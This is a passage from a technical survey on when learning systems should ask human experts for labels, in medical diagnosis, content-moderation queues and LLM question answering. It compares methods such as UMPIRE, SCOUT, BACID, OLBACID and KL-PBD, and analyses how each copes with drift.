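Jarrett and colleagues tested UMPIRE on six datasets. Two came from patients with suspected Alzheimer's disease or with cystic fibrosis, and the other four covered particle physics, hand postures, a video game and artificial data. Each run had 2,000 cases, or 500 for the artificial data, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs. They simulated the apprentice with a program that randomly altered the correct answer with 50% probability.

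These are the average numbers of errors per 2,000 patients on the Alzheimer's data. A single decision can count in more than one column.

| Policy | Accepted a wrong diagnosis | Intervened when the ideal policy would not | Did not ask when apprentice and model were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest immediate cost | 305 | 333 | 333 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method | 275 | 603 | 379 |
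| Lowest cost, plus random requests for 10% | 220 | 284 | 265 |
| Lowest cost, plus random requests at UMPIRE's rate | 128 | 211 | 175 |
| UMPIRE | 90 | 130 | 125 |

Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn version of the model at a time, nearly doubled the needless interventions. This is expected, because it explores actions that give no feedback.

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because Jarrett and colleagues fitted the random policy afterwards to roughly match UMPIRE's request rate at each stage. UMPIRE's remaining advantage therefore comes from better choices of which patients to refer to the expert. It accepted 30% fewer wrong diagnoses on the Alzheimer's data and between 14% and 73% fewer on the other datasets, and it had the lowest regret on all six. The advantage shrank when the expert's answers were noisier or the penalty for each request was smaller.

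Unlike the simulated apprentice, a real one would probably make more mistakes on difficult patients than on easy ones. UMPIRE couldn't use this pattern, because the apprentice's diagnosis never changes the model's probabilities. The system doesn't learn how good the apprentice is, so its estimates can't go out of date when the apprentice is tired or new. But it also ignores a useful second opinion when the apprentice is usually right.

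Jarrett and colleagues assume that neither the patient population nor the senior doctor's way of diagnosing changes. As labels accumulate, the versions of the model come to agree, the estimated benefit of another label disappears, and UMPIRE asks less often. If the hospital then adopts new diagnostic criteria, the versions still agree, but on outdated answers. Jarrett and colleagues suggest keeping a small probability of random requests so that the model eventually learns the right answers. Under drift, this optional addition may be the only way to detect the change.

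### Testing under an error limit

Gangrade and colleagues limit the total number of mistakes, but many of these could come in the first weeks, which a hospital might not accept. Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, add a limit on the error rate that applies from the first patient onwards. Each patient either gets a test, which reveals whether they have the disease, or a prediction that nobody checks. Their method, SCOUT, aims to use as few tests as possible while ensuring that

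$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{error rate over the first }t\text{ patients}\le\alpha\text{ for every }t\le T\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Baharav and colleagues assume that a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of symptoms into a probability, correctly describes the risk of disease. If the hospital knew the weights and the mix of patients, it could test everyone whose risk lies in a band around 50%, just wide enough to keep the expected error rate at $\alpha$, and make predictions for the rest. SCOUT estimates the weights from earlier tests, so it uses a wider band and narrows it as the estimates improve. Baharav and colleagues prove that SCOUT keeps to the error limit and that the number of extra tests grows roughly with the square root of the number of patients.

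With an error limit of 5% and 95% confidence, one of SCOUT's safety margins is enough to make it test every one of roughly the first 4,500 patients. In simulations of a simplified version, the error rate started far below the limit and rose towards it without crossing it. The policy that knew the true weights often went over the limit by chance because it had no safety margin.

SCOUT never orders tests at random. Suppose a new variant of a virus causes symptoms that previously indicated a healthy patient. Patients with this variant fall outside the band, so SCOUT predicts "healthy", orders no test and gets no label that could correct the weights. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes fixed weights and an unchanging mix of patients. Baharav and colleagues leave changing populations to future work.

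Even if the hospital could measure the error rate, the error limit would also be poor at detecting a recent rise in errors, because it applies to the average since launch. If the system errs on 4% of the first million patients and then on 50% of the next 10,000, the average rises only to 4.5%, still under a limit of 5%.

### Random and chosen requests after a change

UMPIRE and SCOUT make more useful requests than random selection would, as long as nothing changes. Both choose cases the current model is unsure about, so neither requests labels where the model is confident. *Active learning with drifting streaming data* (Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues) describes this as a general weakness of asking about the most uncertain cases, because drift can also occur far from the boundary between two answers. The 2023 survey *Active learning for data streams* points out that watching the features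 alone doesn't help if only the correct answers change, which is also a limitation of the bank's detector of unfamiliar inputs.

Réveillard and colleagues' most cautious method is an extreme example. It answers a question without asking the expert only if the question lies between earlier ones to which the expert gave the same answer. The method never makes a mistake as long as each answer covers a fixed region without dents or holes. But once questions with the same expert answer surround an area, the method never asks the expert there again, so if the correct answer changed, it would keep giving the old one.

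Random requests do reach such places, but one caught mistake proves much less than it does in Gangrade and colleagues' theory. In that theory, the best rule never errs, so a single mistake shows that a rule is not the best. Suppose a hospital system keeps 9,000 diagnoses a month and gets 180 of them wrong. Then 200 of the monthly patients start coming from a new group, and the model confidently misdiagnoses half of them. Random requests for 1% of kept cases give 90 labels a month. On average, these reveal one of the 100 new mistakes and about two of the old kind. The hospital would need more than 2,000 labels, or about two years of random requests, to tell reliably that the overall error rate has risen from 2% to 3%.

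Once a random request has found a mistake, targeted requests can speed up detection. The senior doctor could examine the next 20 patients who resemble the misdiagnosed one. About ten of the 20 diagnoses should be wrong if the mistake came from the new group, but hardly any if it was an isolated slip. At about three caught mistakes a month, this adds about 60 examinations to the original 90 and could reveal the problem within a month or two. However, the hospital needs a way to recognise similar patients.

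*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) combines the two kinds of request in a similar way. Its method splits a fixed budget of labels at each step between places near the model's earlier errors, with more requests near larger errors, and places without recent labels. To choose the latter, it divides the range of possible inputs into cells, picks a cell at random and accepts it with a probability that grows with the time since its last label. With 100 cells, a cell last checked 50 steps ago has a 50% chance of being accepted if picked, and after 100 steps it is certain to be accepted. The method raises an alarm if the largest errors, or the spread of the errors, rise above their normal range.

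Pyeon and colleagues report that their method detected local drift with fewer labels than other methods, on artificial data and on British electricity prices. It checks rare kinds of case as often as common ones, which ordinary random requests do not. This helps find a small group of misdiagnosed patients, but the labels no longer reflect the overall error rate unless the developers reweight them, as the bank would have to do with its random reviews.

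A hospital would find the method hard to copy directly because the method chooses which inputs to label, while a hospital has to wait for a suitable patient to arrive. The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features, each divided into five ranges, make almost ten million cells, and a senior doctor with 90 examinations a month could check very few of them.

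## Content moderation, with posts waiting in a queue for review

On a large social platform, a post that needs human review joins a queue, unlike in the hospital example, where the senior doctor's diagnosis arrives as soon as the system asks for it. Every post the system adds to the queue can make others wait longer. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or about four million posts a month per reviewer.

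They model a system that decides which posts join the queue and learns only from the ones reviewers reach. Like the senior doctor, the reviewers are always right, but the delay before each label now depends on the system's decisions. Once reviewers are busy, sending them more posts doesn't produce more labels. If they finish one post every two minutes and 30 are waiting, the next post's label takes about an hour. With 300 waiting, it takes ten hours, and the reviewers still produce 30 labels an hour.

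### How platforms choose posts

Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that may remove a post automatically when it predicts a violation with near certainty, and otherwise ranks the post for review. In late 2024, Meta, Facebook's owner, said this ranking considered how much harm a post could do, how fast it was spreading and how likely it was to break the rules. Meta uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology. Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported. Many of these posts were minor or clearly harmless, and Meta found that many of the resulting decisions did little to improve the technology.

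Ranking posts this way should give the model more examples of violations. It is less likely to uncover harmful posts that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence, because those come last. User reports can reveal some of them, although Meta also uses automation to decide some reported posts without human review.

Reviewers' labels can be useful even for the highest-ranked posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates moderators who work down a list of tweets ranked by hatefulness score and engagement, reviewing as many as they have time for. The researchers inspected the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores and found that, on average, 38% were offensive but not hate speech, because they did not target a protected group.

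Other systems use two fixed thresholds. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes one that allows posts with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to reviewers. The researchers chose the thresholds that sent the fewest posts to review while allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of non-hateful posts. Such thresholds do not depend on how many reviewers are working or how many posts are waiting.

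### What a review can save

Lykouris and Weng divide time into short periods, with at most one new post in each. The system is given the post's type, such as a certain kind of text or video, but not the individual post's harm per period, $c$, which is positive for harmful posts and negative for worthwhile ones. The system immediately leaves the post up or removes it, and may also admit it to the review queue. A reviewer who reaches the post sees $c$ and reverses the decision if it was wrong.

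Without a review, the system must treat all posts of type $k$ alike. Leaving them up does damage through the harmful ones, and removing them loses the worthwhile ones. The better of the two choices has an average loss per period of

$$r_k=\min\big(\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)\mid k],\;\mathbb{E}[\max(-c,0)\mid k]\big).$$

If people view posts of this type for $\ell_k$ periods, an immediate review saves $r_k\ell_k$ on average.

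This can differ a lot from how borderline a type looks. Suppose every post of type A is slightly harmful, with $c=0.1$. The system can remove them all without a mistake, so $r_k=0$ and reviewing them would not reduce losses. Now suppose 80% of type B posts are worthwhile, with $c=-1$, and 20% are harmful, with $c=2$. The average harm is $-0.4$, so the system leaves them all up, and the harmful ones cause an average loss of 0.4 per post per period. A rule that sends posts to reviewers when their type's average harm is between $-0.2$ and $0.2$ would send all of type A and none of type B.

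### Admitting posts when the queue has room

Lykouris and Weng's first algorithm, BACID, assumes that the system already knows $r_k$ for every type. It admits a new post if

$$\beta\,r_k\,\ell_k\;\geq\;Q_k(t),$$

where $Q_k(t)$ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The left side measures what a review would save, and the right side stands in for the delay that another admission would cause. The constant $\beta$ puts them on the same scale. Lykouris and Weng set it to $1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$ for $K$ types and a longest lifetime of $\ell_{\max}$.

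With two types that both last 5,000 periods, $\beta$ is 0.01. The left side for type B is then 20, so BACID admits its posts while at most 20 are waiting. For a type with $r_k=0.05$, the limit is two. If half the reviewers go home, the queues fill up and BACID admits fewer posts without anyone changing a threshold.

Reviewers choose the type of post for which review speed times the number waiting is largest, then take the oldest post of that type. If 10 texts that take a minute each and 15 videos that take two minutes each are waiting, reviewers take a text next.

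If $\beta$ is too small, the system leaves reviewers idle while it makes mistakes they could have corrected, though Lykouris and Weng prove that this extra loss is at most proportional to $1/\beta$. Posts wait too long if $\beta$ is too large. No type can have more than $\beta r_k\ell_k+1$ posts waiting, so the loss from delay grows roughly in proportion to $K\beta\ell_{\max}$. Setting $\beta=1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$ keeps both losses on the order of $\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$.

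### Regret with a queue

The benchmark for regret is an idealised policy that knows every $r_k$ and gets reviews without any delay. It is limited only by the number of reviews that can be done within each window of at most $w$ periods. BACID's average regret per period satisfies

$$\text{Reg}_{\text{BACID}}\;\lesssim\; w\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}+K,$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

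This average doesn't have to shrink as the system runs longer, because real posts always have to wait for review, unlike the benchmark's posts. Saketos and colleagues instead use a benchmark that faces the same queue as the learner. Lykouris and Weng's bound does show how the regret depends on how long posts stay in view. If they stay in view 100 times longer, the bound on BACID's regret grows about tenfold, while the regret of a policy that never asks for reviews, or always does, can grow a hundredfold.

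Suppose a post arrives in every period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. The ideal policy gets half the posts reviewed. But if all the posts are of one type, any fixed threshold on that type's score defers either all of them or none. Deferring all of them adds one post to the backlog every two periods, until reviewers reach each post only after people have stopped viewing it.

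Lykouris and Weng also show that BACID's dependence on the lifetime is close to the best possible. In one simple setting, every deterministic policy that uses the same rule throughout has average regret of at least $\sqrt{\ell_{\max}}/6$.

### BACID against fixed rules

Lykouris and Weng simulated 500,000 periods with two types of post. One type was mostly harmless, with an average harm of $-1$, and the other was borderline, with an average of 0.1. Harm within each type had a standard deviation of 1. In each block of 5,000 periods, nine reviewers worked for the first 4,000 and two for the last 1,000.

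BACID's regret stayed close to zero. The alternatives had much higher regret, which generally grew in proportion to the lifetime of posts, from 50 to 500 periods. Lykouris and Weng show these results only as graphs, but the settings explain most of them.

A review saves about 0.35 per period on a borderline post and 0.08 on a mostly harmless one, but the reviewers can't keep up with every borderline post. About 0.4 borderline posts arrive per period, and the reviewers can handle only 0.38 on average. The backlog therefore grows by about 100 posts every 5,000 periods, and before long reviews come too late to matter. Reviewing only the mostly harmless posts avoids this but wastes the reviewers' time.

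A more flexible rule admits as many posts as the reviewers on duty can handle on average, but it ignores how many are already waiting. This leaves no spare capacity, so a backlog that builds up by chance can last a long time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) makes a related criticism of judging workplace AI tools by the average time per task. With lifetimes of 500 periods, BACID's formula allows at most six borderline posts and two mostly harmless ones to wait, which even two reviewers would clear in about 80 periods.

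The simulation probably overstates the advantage over real platforms, because none of the simulated alternatives resembles a method from Meta that Lykouris and Weng describe. Whenever a reviewer becomes free, that method chooses from all available posts the one where a review should prevent the most harm, so it already responds to the number of reviewers.

### When no one ever reviews a video

A real system has to estimate $r_k$ from reviewed posts. An optimistic bandit method would use the highest plausible value of $r_k$. If the value is too high, the system admits more posts of that type, and their labels bring the estimate down. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail completely, using an example with texts and videos. These are the settings in their simulation, which ran for 100,000 periods with one reviewer who finished a post every two periods on average:

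| | Texts | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are harmful | 50% | 95% |
| Lifetime in periods | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrivals per period, first 5,000 periods | 1 | 0 |
| Arrivals per period, afterwards | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Loss per period if the system knows the type well | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Loss per period if it leaves every post up | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Each harmful post has $c=1$ and each worthwhile post has $c=-1$. By the time the first video arrives, the text queue is full. BACID's formula allows at least 36 texts to wait, but only eight videos, even if the system assumes the highest possible loss for videos. Texts also arrive faster than the reviewer can review them, so their queue stays full. The reviewer always takes a post from the longer queue, so never gets to a video.

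About 38,000 videos arrive in the simulation, and the optimistic system gets no label for any of them. It leaves up posts of unknown types, so about 36,000 harmful videos stay on the platform. Removing unknown types wouldn't solve the problem, because if the videos were mostly harmless, the system would wrongly remove most of them.

The optimistic system counts only what a review saves on the post itself. For a text, that is $0.5\times10{,}000=5{,}000$. For a video, it is at most 1,000, so the system puts texts first. But a few video labels would show that videos are mostly harmful, and the system would start to remove them. Removing them would save 900 per later video, or about 34 million for all 38,000.

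The failure depends on how long videos last relative to texts. If videos disappear very quickly, leaving them up does little damage. If they last more than roughly half as long as texts, their queue can grow longer than the text queue, and the reviewer gets to them. Lykouris and Weng found the largest losses between these two cases. A platform could avoid the problem by reserving a share of reviewers' time for each queue, which Lykouris and Weng mention as an option in Facebook's system.

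### Reviewing posts for their labels

OLBACID, the second algorithm, adds a priority queue for posts whose labels the system needs. The queue holds at most one post, and reviewers always take that post first. To decide which posts may enter, the system estimates the average harm of each type from its $n_k$ reviewed posts, with a margin of error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8\ln t}{n_k}},$$

where $\sigma$ is a limit on how much posts of the same type vary. A post may enter if the range includes both clearly harmful and clearly harmless averages, because the system then doesn't know whether to remove posts of this type or leave them up. All other posts go through the optimistic version of BACID.

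In the simulation, OLBACID identified videos as harmful early on. By the formula, videos stop qualifying for the priority queue after about 83 labels, which takes roughly 400 periods. Random requests would also have selected videos, but would have continued at the same rate after it was clear that videos were harmful. A platform could instead assign some reviewers to label posts full-time, but Lykouris and Weng object that this wastes those reviewers' time when the main queue is long.

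The average regret, leaving out the window length and smaller terms, is

$$\text{Reg}_{\text{OLBACID}}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}+\frac{K\ell_{\max}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

The first term is the same as for BACID. The second is the extra loss from having to learn, which shrinks as the number of periods $T$ grows.

The priority queue is short, but it can still take up much of the reviewers' time, since a new post can enter as soon as the last one is done. Exactly half of the texts in the simulation are harmful, so removing them all is no better or worse than leaving them all up. The system keeps collecting labels to determine which is better, and it would need about 1.8 million to stop, far more than the reviewer can produce in 100,000 periods. Once the system has enough labels for videos, texts in the priority queue take up about three quarters of the reviewer's time. This does little harm here,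 because texts also gain the most from review. On a platform with many evenly balanced types of post, it could crowd out more useful reviews.

### Too many types to count

Real posts have so many features that almost every post could be its own type. BACID would then badly underestimate the queue. If a thousand posts were waiting, each of a different type, BACID would count none of them as ahead of a new post of yet another type.

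Lykouris and Weng's third algorithm, COLBACID, groups types that take about equally long to review and counts all the waiting posts in each group. It also assumes that the expected losses from leaving a post up and from removing it are both weighted sums of the post's features, so a label for one type improves the estimates for others. Because reviewers take posts within each group in order of arrival, the only labels missing from a group's earlier admitted posts are those of posts still in the queue. The admission rule limits the number of these posts, which also limits how far the training data can lag behind.

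With suitable groups, the main term of the regret no longer depends on the number of types. It grows with $\ell_{\max}^{2/3}$, so it rises faster with the lifetime of posts than BACID's bound does. Lykouris and Weng didn't simulate this version.

All three algorithms take each post's type as given. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) examines the case where a model has to predict the type and its mistakes also delay other posts. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a similar problem in customer service, where a chatbot's success rates are unknown at first and human agents handle the tasks it can't resolve.

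### Changes the system can and can't follow

The guarantees hold even when the mix of posts and the number of reviewers change over time, and the system doesn't have to predict either. OLBACID can also cope with a type that first appears late, as the videos did. It has no labels for that type, so the posts qualify for the priority queue straight away. This works only if the system recognises the posts as a separate type. It would count a new kind of abuse that looks like ordinary jokes as jokes, and it might already have thousands of labels for those.

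Lykouris and Weng assume that the harmfulness of each type never changes, so their guarantees don't cover concept drift. Suppose reviewers have judged 10,000 posts containing a certain phrase, and all were worthwhile ($c=-1$). Then the phrase becomes a coded insult, and every new post containing it is harmful ($c=1$). OLBACID averages all the labels it has collected, so it would need more than 10,000 new ones before it started to remove these posts. The priority queue wouldn't help for most of that time, because the range around the old average is too narrow for the system to treat these posts as uncertain.

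An obvious remedy is to use only recent labels. Lykouris and Weng mention other work on queues that does this to track changing service speeds, but leave changing harmfulness for future research. In OLBACID, dropping old labels would also make the system regularly recheck types it had settled, because a type's margin of error would grow as its labels expired, until its posts qualified for the priority queue again.

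These checks could take up a lot of reviewers' time. For clear-cut types like this one, OLBACID needs about 90 current labels per type under the simulation's settings. A platform with 1,000 such types would need about 90,000 reviews in every window to keep its estimates settled. If the window is a month and each review takes a minute, that is 1,500 hours a month. A longer window would require fewer reviews per month but take longer to reveal a change.

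Like the device that treats its cloud model's predictions as correct, the algorithms can't detect expert drift, so they would count stricter reviewing as a rise in harmful posts. A deliberate change in the platform's rules would have the same effect, and the system would keep averaging labels from before and after the change.

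## A language model whose errors only busy experts can reveal

In Saketos and colleagues' question-answering system, a language model gives each answer a confidence level. Deferred questions wait in a queue, as posts do in content moderation, and only an expert's review reveals whether the model was right. Because the experts make no mistakes and the model is fixed, the system only has to learn how often the model is right at each confidence level.

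In the tests, the model answers each question 20 times, and the system takes the most common answer. The confidence level is the share of the 20 answers that match that answer. The deferral rule uses no other information about the question, so it treats an arithmetic problem and a medical one the same way if 18 answers agreed on each.

### What a deferral costs

Let $B$ be the number of questions already waiting. Let $r$ equal 1 if the system defers the new question and 0 if it accepts the model's answer, and let $z$ equal 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The cost of one round is

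$$c_{\text{wait}}\,B+c_{\text{review}}\,r+c_{\text{error}}\,(1-r)(1-z).$$

In the main tests, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round.

If the system knew the model's accuracy $h_j$ at every confidence level $j$, the best rule would be to defer when

$$h_j<1-\frac{M_t(B)}{c_{\text{error}}}.$$

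Here $M_t(B)$ is the full cost of a deferral, including the review and the future costs of making the queue one question longer. Without a waiting cost, the accuracy cutoff would be 75%. With it, the cutoff for the last question of a run is 69% if the queue is empty, 35% if four questions are waiting and 9% if seven are. Cutoffs for earlier questions are the same or lower, because a longer queue also raises the cost of deferring later questions.

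### One lucky review

Averaging the reviews so far is the obvious way to estimate the model's accuracies, but it can make the system stop deferring too early. Suppose waiting costs nothing, so the cutoff is 75%, and the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level. The system has no reviews at first, so it defers the first question. If the model got that question right, which has a 60% chance, the average is 100%, so the system accepts every later answer at this level and never gets another review. Over 10,000 questions, the model then makes about 4,000 errors, which cost about 4,000 in total, while deferring all the questions would have cost 2,500.

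If the system underestimates the language model's accuracy, it keeps deferring cases to experts, and each review adds evidence that helps correct the estimate. It loses its supply of labels only if it overestimates the model's accuracy and stops deferring.

Saketos and colleagues tested this method on competition mathematics with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Over 100 runs, the method's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658, depending on luck early in the run. In all nine combinations of model and dataset they tried, runs that deferred less tended to have much higher regret.

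### Acting on a lower bound

Their own method, KL-PBD, uses the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the reviews. If experts have reviewed $n$ answers at some level and a share $\hat h$ was right, this lower confidence bound is the smallest $q$ for which

$$n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat h,q)\leq \log T+\log\log T,$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds in the run and

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

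The last quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when $p=q$ and grows as an accuracy of $q$ becomes a worse explanation for an observed share $p$. For $T=50{,}000$, the right side of the inequality is 13.2. If 90% of the reviewed answers were right, the bounds are as follows:

| Reviews | Right answers | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 180 | 0.76 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 0.86 |

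KL-PBD treats these bounds as the true accuracies and applies the best rule for them. With a cutoff of 75%, it keeps deferring questions at this level until it has about 180 reviews. A single lucky answer does not make it stop deferring early, because the bound after one right answer is only about 0.000002.

OLBACID, the content-moderation algorithm, has a separate queue for posts whose labels it needs. KL-PBD doesn't need one, because a low bound is enough to favor deferral. However, its cutoff also depends on how many questions are waiting. If 18 of 20 reviewed answers were right and five questions are waiting, the cutoff is at most 27%, so KL-PBD accepts the model's answer despite having little evidence.

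When its pessimistic bounds are low at every level, KL-PBD overestimates how many later questions will need an expert. It therefore overestimates the harm of filling the queue, and may accept an answer that the best policy would defer.

### How the regret grows

The regret bounds allow for this. With $K$ confidence levels, KL-PBD's regret grows at most in proportion to $K\log T/\gamma$ if every accuracy is at least $\gamma$ away from the cutoffs. Without that condition, it grows at most roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$. Saketos and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in general.

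Learning adds more loss when a level's accuracy is near the cutoff, because it takes many more reviews. With a cutoff of 75% again, KL-PBD needs about 180 reviews before it accepts answers at a level with 90% accuracy. Each review adds 0.15 more loss than accepting would have, for a total of 27. At a level with 79% accuracy, it needs about 3,000 reviews, and each adds only 0.04 more loss, for a total of about 120.

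The benchmark policy has to use the same confidence levels as KL-PBD, so regret doesn't include what the system loses if those levels are uninformative. If all questions had the same level, there would be little to learn, and regret could be low even though the system couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones.

### Tests on mathematics and medicine

The researchers used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and multiple-choice questions from medical exams (MedMCQA). They drew 100,000 questions at random from each dataset and used the answer key as the expert. These are the average regrets over 100 runs:

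| Model and dataset | Plain average | Confidence taken as accuracy | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 426 | 256 | 100 | 35 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 1,057 | 232 | 424 | 108 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 2,237 | 2,579 | 100 | 40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 1,468 | 146 | 288 | 94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 1,264 | 529 | 452 | 159 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 2,443 | 1,501 | 106 | 75 |

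Taking the confidence at face value requires no learning, and it beat KL-PBD in two of the four mathematics tests, where confidence was a fair guide to accuracy. It failed on the medical questions, where Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 68%, even when all 20 answers agreed.

KL-PBD+ is a less cautious variant that replaces $\log T+\log\log T$ with the logarithm of the ratio of questions to reviews at each level. It had the lowest regret in all six tests.

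A more accurate model gives the system less to learn from. Halfway through a run on GSM8K, KL-PBD had 2,649 reviews for Qwen3-4B and 9,901 for the weaker Qwen3-0.6B, so its bounds were looser for Qwen3-4B.

The experiments also included a version of KL-PBD+ that ignores the queue unless it is full, to measure the value of taking the queue into account. The regrets below are for Qwen3-4B on 50,000 medical questions.

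| Chance that experts finish a question in a round | KL-PBD+ | Same method, ignoring the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 8,605 |
| 35% | 39 | 3,074 |
| 50% | 31 | 585 |
| 70% | 30 | 285 |
| 100% | 42 | 42 |

With the slowest experts, methods that ignored the queue filled it in roughly half of all rounds. When experts finish every question immediately, no queue forms, so these methods make the same decisions as the versions that account for the queue.

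### When the model gets worse

The theory assumes that the accuracies never change, and none of the tests includes drift. The remaining examples apply KL-PBD's formulas to situations that Saketos and colleagues didn't test, again with a cutoff of 75% and no waiting costs.

Suppose 2,000 questions a month arrive at a confidence level where the model is right 90% of the time. After about 180 reviews, KL-PBD accepts all answers at this level. Then the model's accuracy there falls to 50%. The bound depends only on $T$ and the reviews, so it does not change. The model now makes 1,000 errors a month instead of 200, and the system receives no labels that would reveal the increase.

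One possible cause is that the provider has replaced the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 model endpoints from ten providers over more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive. The checks compare the probabilities a model gives for a single token, and cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. They can't show whether the model became less accurate, but an operator could treat a detected change as a reason to discard the old reviews and start again.

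New kinds of question can have the same effect even if the model stays the same. Qwen3-4B is right on about 95% of the GSM8K questions, but on only 79% of medical questions for which all its answers agree. If customers move from arithmetic to medicine, the accuracy at a given confidence level falls. This is input drift, but it amounts to concept drift for the deferral rule, which uses only the confidence level.

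When the model improves, KL-PBD detects the change but wastes experts' time first. If 400 reviews showed an accuracy of 50% and the model then improves to 90%, KL-PBD keeps deferring cases and collecting labels. But the old reviews slow it down, so it needs about 1,250 new ones before it accepts the model's answers, compared with 180 if it had started afresh.

KL-PBD+ has a partial safeguard, although its designers didn't present it as one. Its margin grows as unreviewed questions accumulate, which slowly lowers the bound until the system defers another question for review. At the level with 90% accuracy, experts would review about one question in 900 after the first 10,000, and one in 8,000 after the first 100,000. If the reviewed answer is wrong, the bound drops and the system defers the next few questions, which should expose a large decline in accuracy. But reviews become rarer the longer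 the system runs. At 2,000 questions a month, one in 8,000 means one review every four months.

### Expiring old reviews

*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two ways to reduce the influence of old observations. A sliding window uses only the latest observations, and discounting gives each observation less weight as it ages.

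For KL-PBD, reviews would have to expire by age. If the system instead kept the latest 200 reviews at each level, it would never drop any from a level it had stopped reviewing, because no new ones would arrive to replace them. If reviews expire after a month, the bound falls as they disappear, and the system starts deferring again.

At the level with 90% accuracy, this takes about 180 reviews a month, or 9% of the questions. The system would detect a fall to 50% within days, since it checks about six answers a day and each wrong one leads to more checks. At a level with 79% accuracy, the system needs about 3,000 unexpired reviews but gets only 2,000 questions a month, so it would defer them all indefinitely. Keeping reviews for three months would solve that problem but slow the response to a decline in accuracy.

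*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) proves that a standard sliding-window method can't escape the trade-off between relearning things that haven't changed, which happens with short windows, and keeping misleading evidence, which happens with long ones. Even with the best window and at most one change, the method's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as the 2/3 power of the number of rounds, while other methods achieve roughly the square root. The proof covers bandit problems in which every choice reveals its result, so it doesn't carry over directly to a system that learns nothing from accepted answers.

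### A minimum rate of reviews

The other remedy is to keep sending the experts a small random share of questions at every level. This is more necessary when a method has low regret in stable conditions. Garivier and Moulines prove that if a bandit method's regret grows only logarithmically when nothing changes, a change can push its regret up to at least the order of $T/\log T$. The method tries apparently inferior options so rarely that an improvement in one can go undetected for that long.

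The right floor depends on how much loss a late discovery causes. Suppose accuracy at the level with 2,000 questions a month falls from 90% to 50% halfway through a year, and that 20 new reviews are enough to detect the drop. An unnecessary review adds 0.15 to the loss, and accepting an answer after the decline adds 0.25 more than deferring the question.

| Share of accepted answers sent for review | Cost of reviews before the decline | Questions until 20 new reviews | Cost of the delay | Total |
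|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never reached | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 18 | 2,000 | 500 | 518 |
| 5% | 90 | 400 | 100 | 190 |
| 10% | 180 | 200 | 50 | 230 |

In a year without a decline, the 5% floor costs 180, so it is worth having if the chance of such a decline is more than about 6% a year.

*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2025) sets its floor by the same kind of balance. Its method tries every option at regular intervals, tests each statistically for changes, and discards all its records when any test raises an alarm. After each alarm it also increases the floor, since another change now seems more likely. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) combines a change detector with Kullback–Leibler confidence bounds, so its method is a natural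 starting point for a version of KL-PBD that follows drift.

A floor works badly if old reviews keep their full weight. After a year and a half of 5% reviews, the level would have about 2,000 reviews, 90% of them right. If accuracy then fell to 50%, KL-PBD's bound would stay above the cutoff for about 745 more reviews, or over seven months at 100 reviews a month. The latest 20 reviews would show the problem within a week. Mendelson and Tadmor prove a similar result for a bandit method that picks a random option at a fixed rate and otherwise picks the option with the best average. Whatever the rate, a single change can cause regret of at least $T/8$.

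The floor also has to apply separately at each confidence level. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), which covers human audits of scores given by a language model, recommends a minimum audit rate in each segment because a good overall average can hide segments that nobody audits.

Saketos and colleagues did include a floor in one of the rival methods they tested, to guard against premature optimism. The floor forced a deferral with probability $2/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, which is 2% after 10,000 rounds and 0.2% after a million. A shrinking floor makes sense if accuracies never change, but under drift the system would take longer to detect a decline in accuracy the longer it ran.

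### Expert answers that also improve the classifier

KL-PBD uses expert answers only to decide when to trust a fixed model. Réveillard and colleagues study a question-answering system that starts with no knowledge and also uses expert answers to classify later questions. A text model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions lie close together, and the system stores the expert's label for every question it defers.

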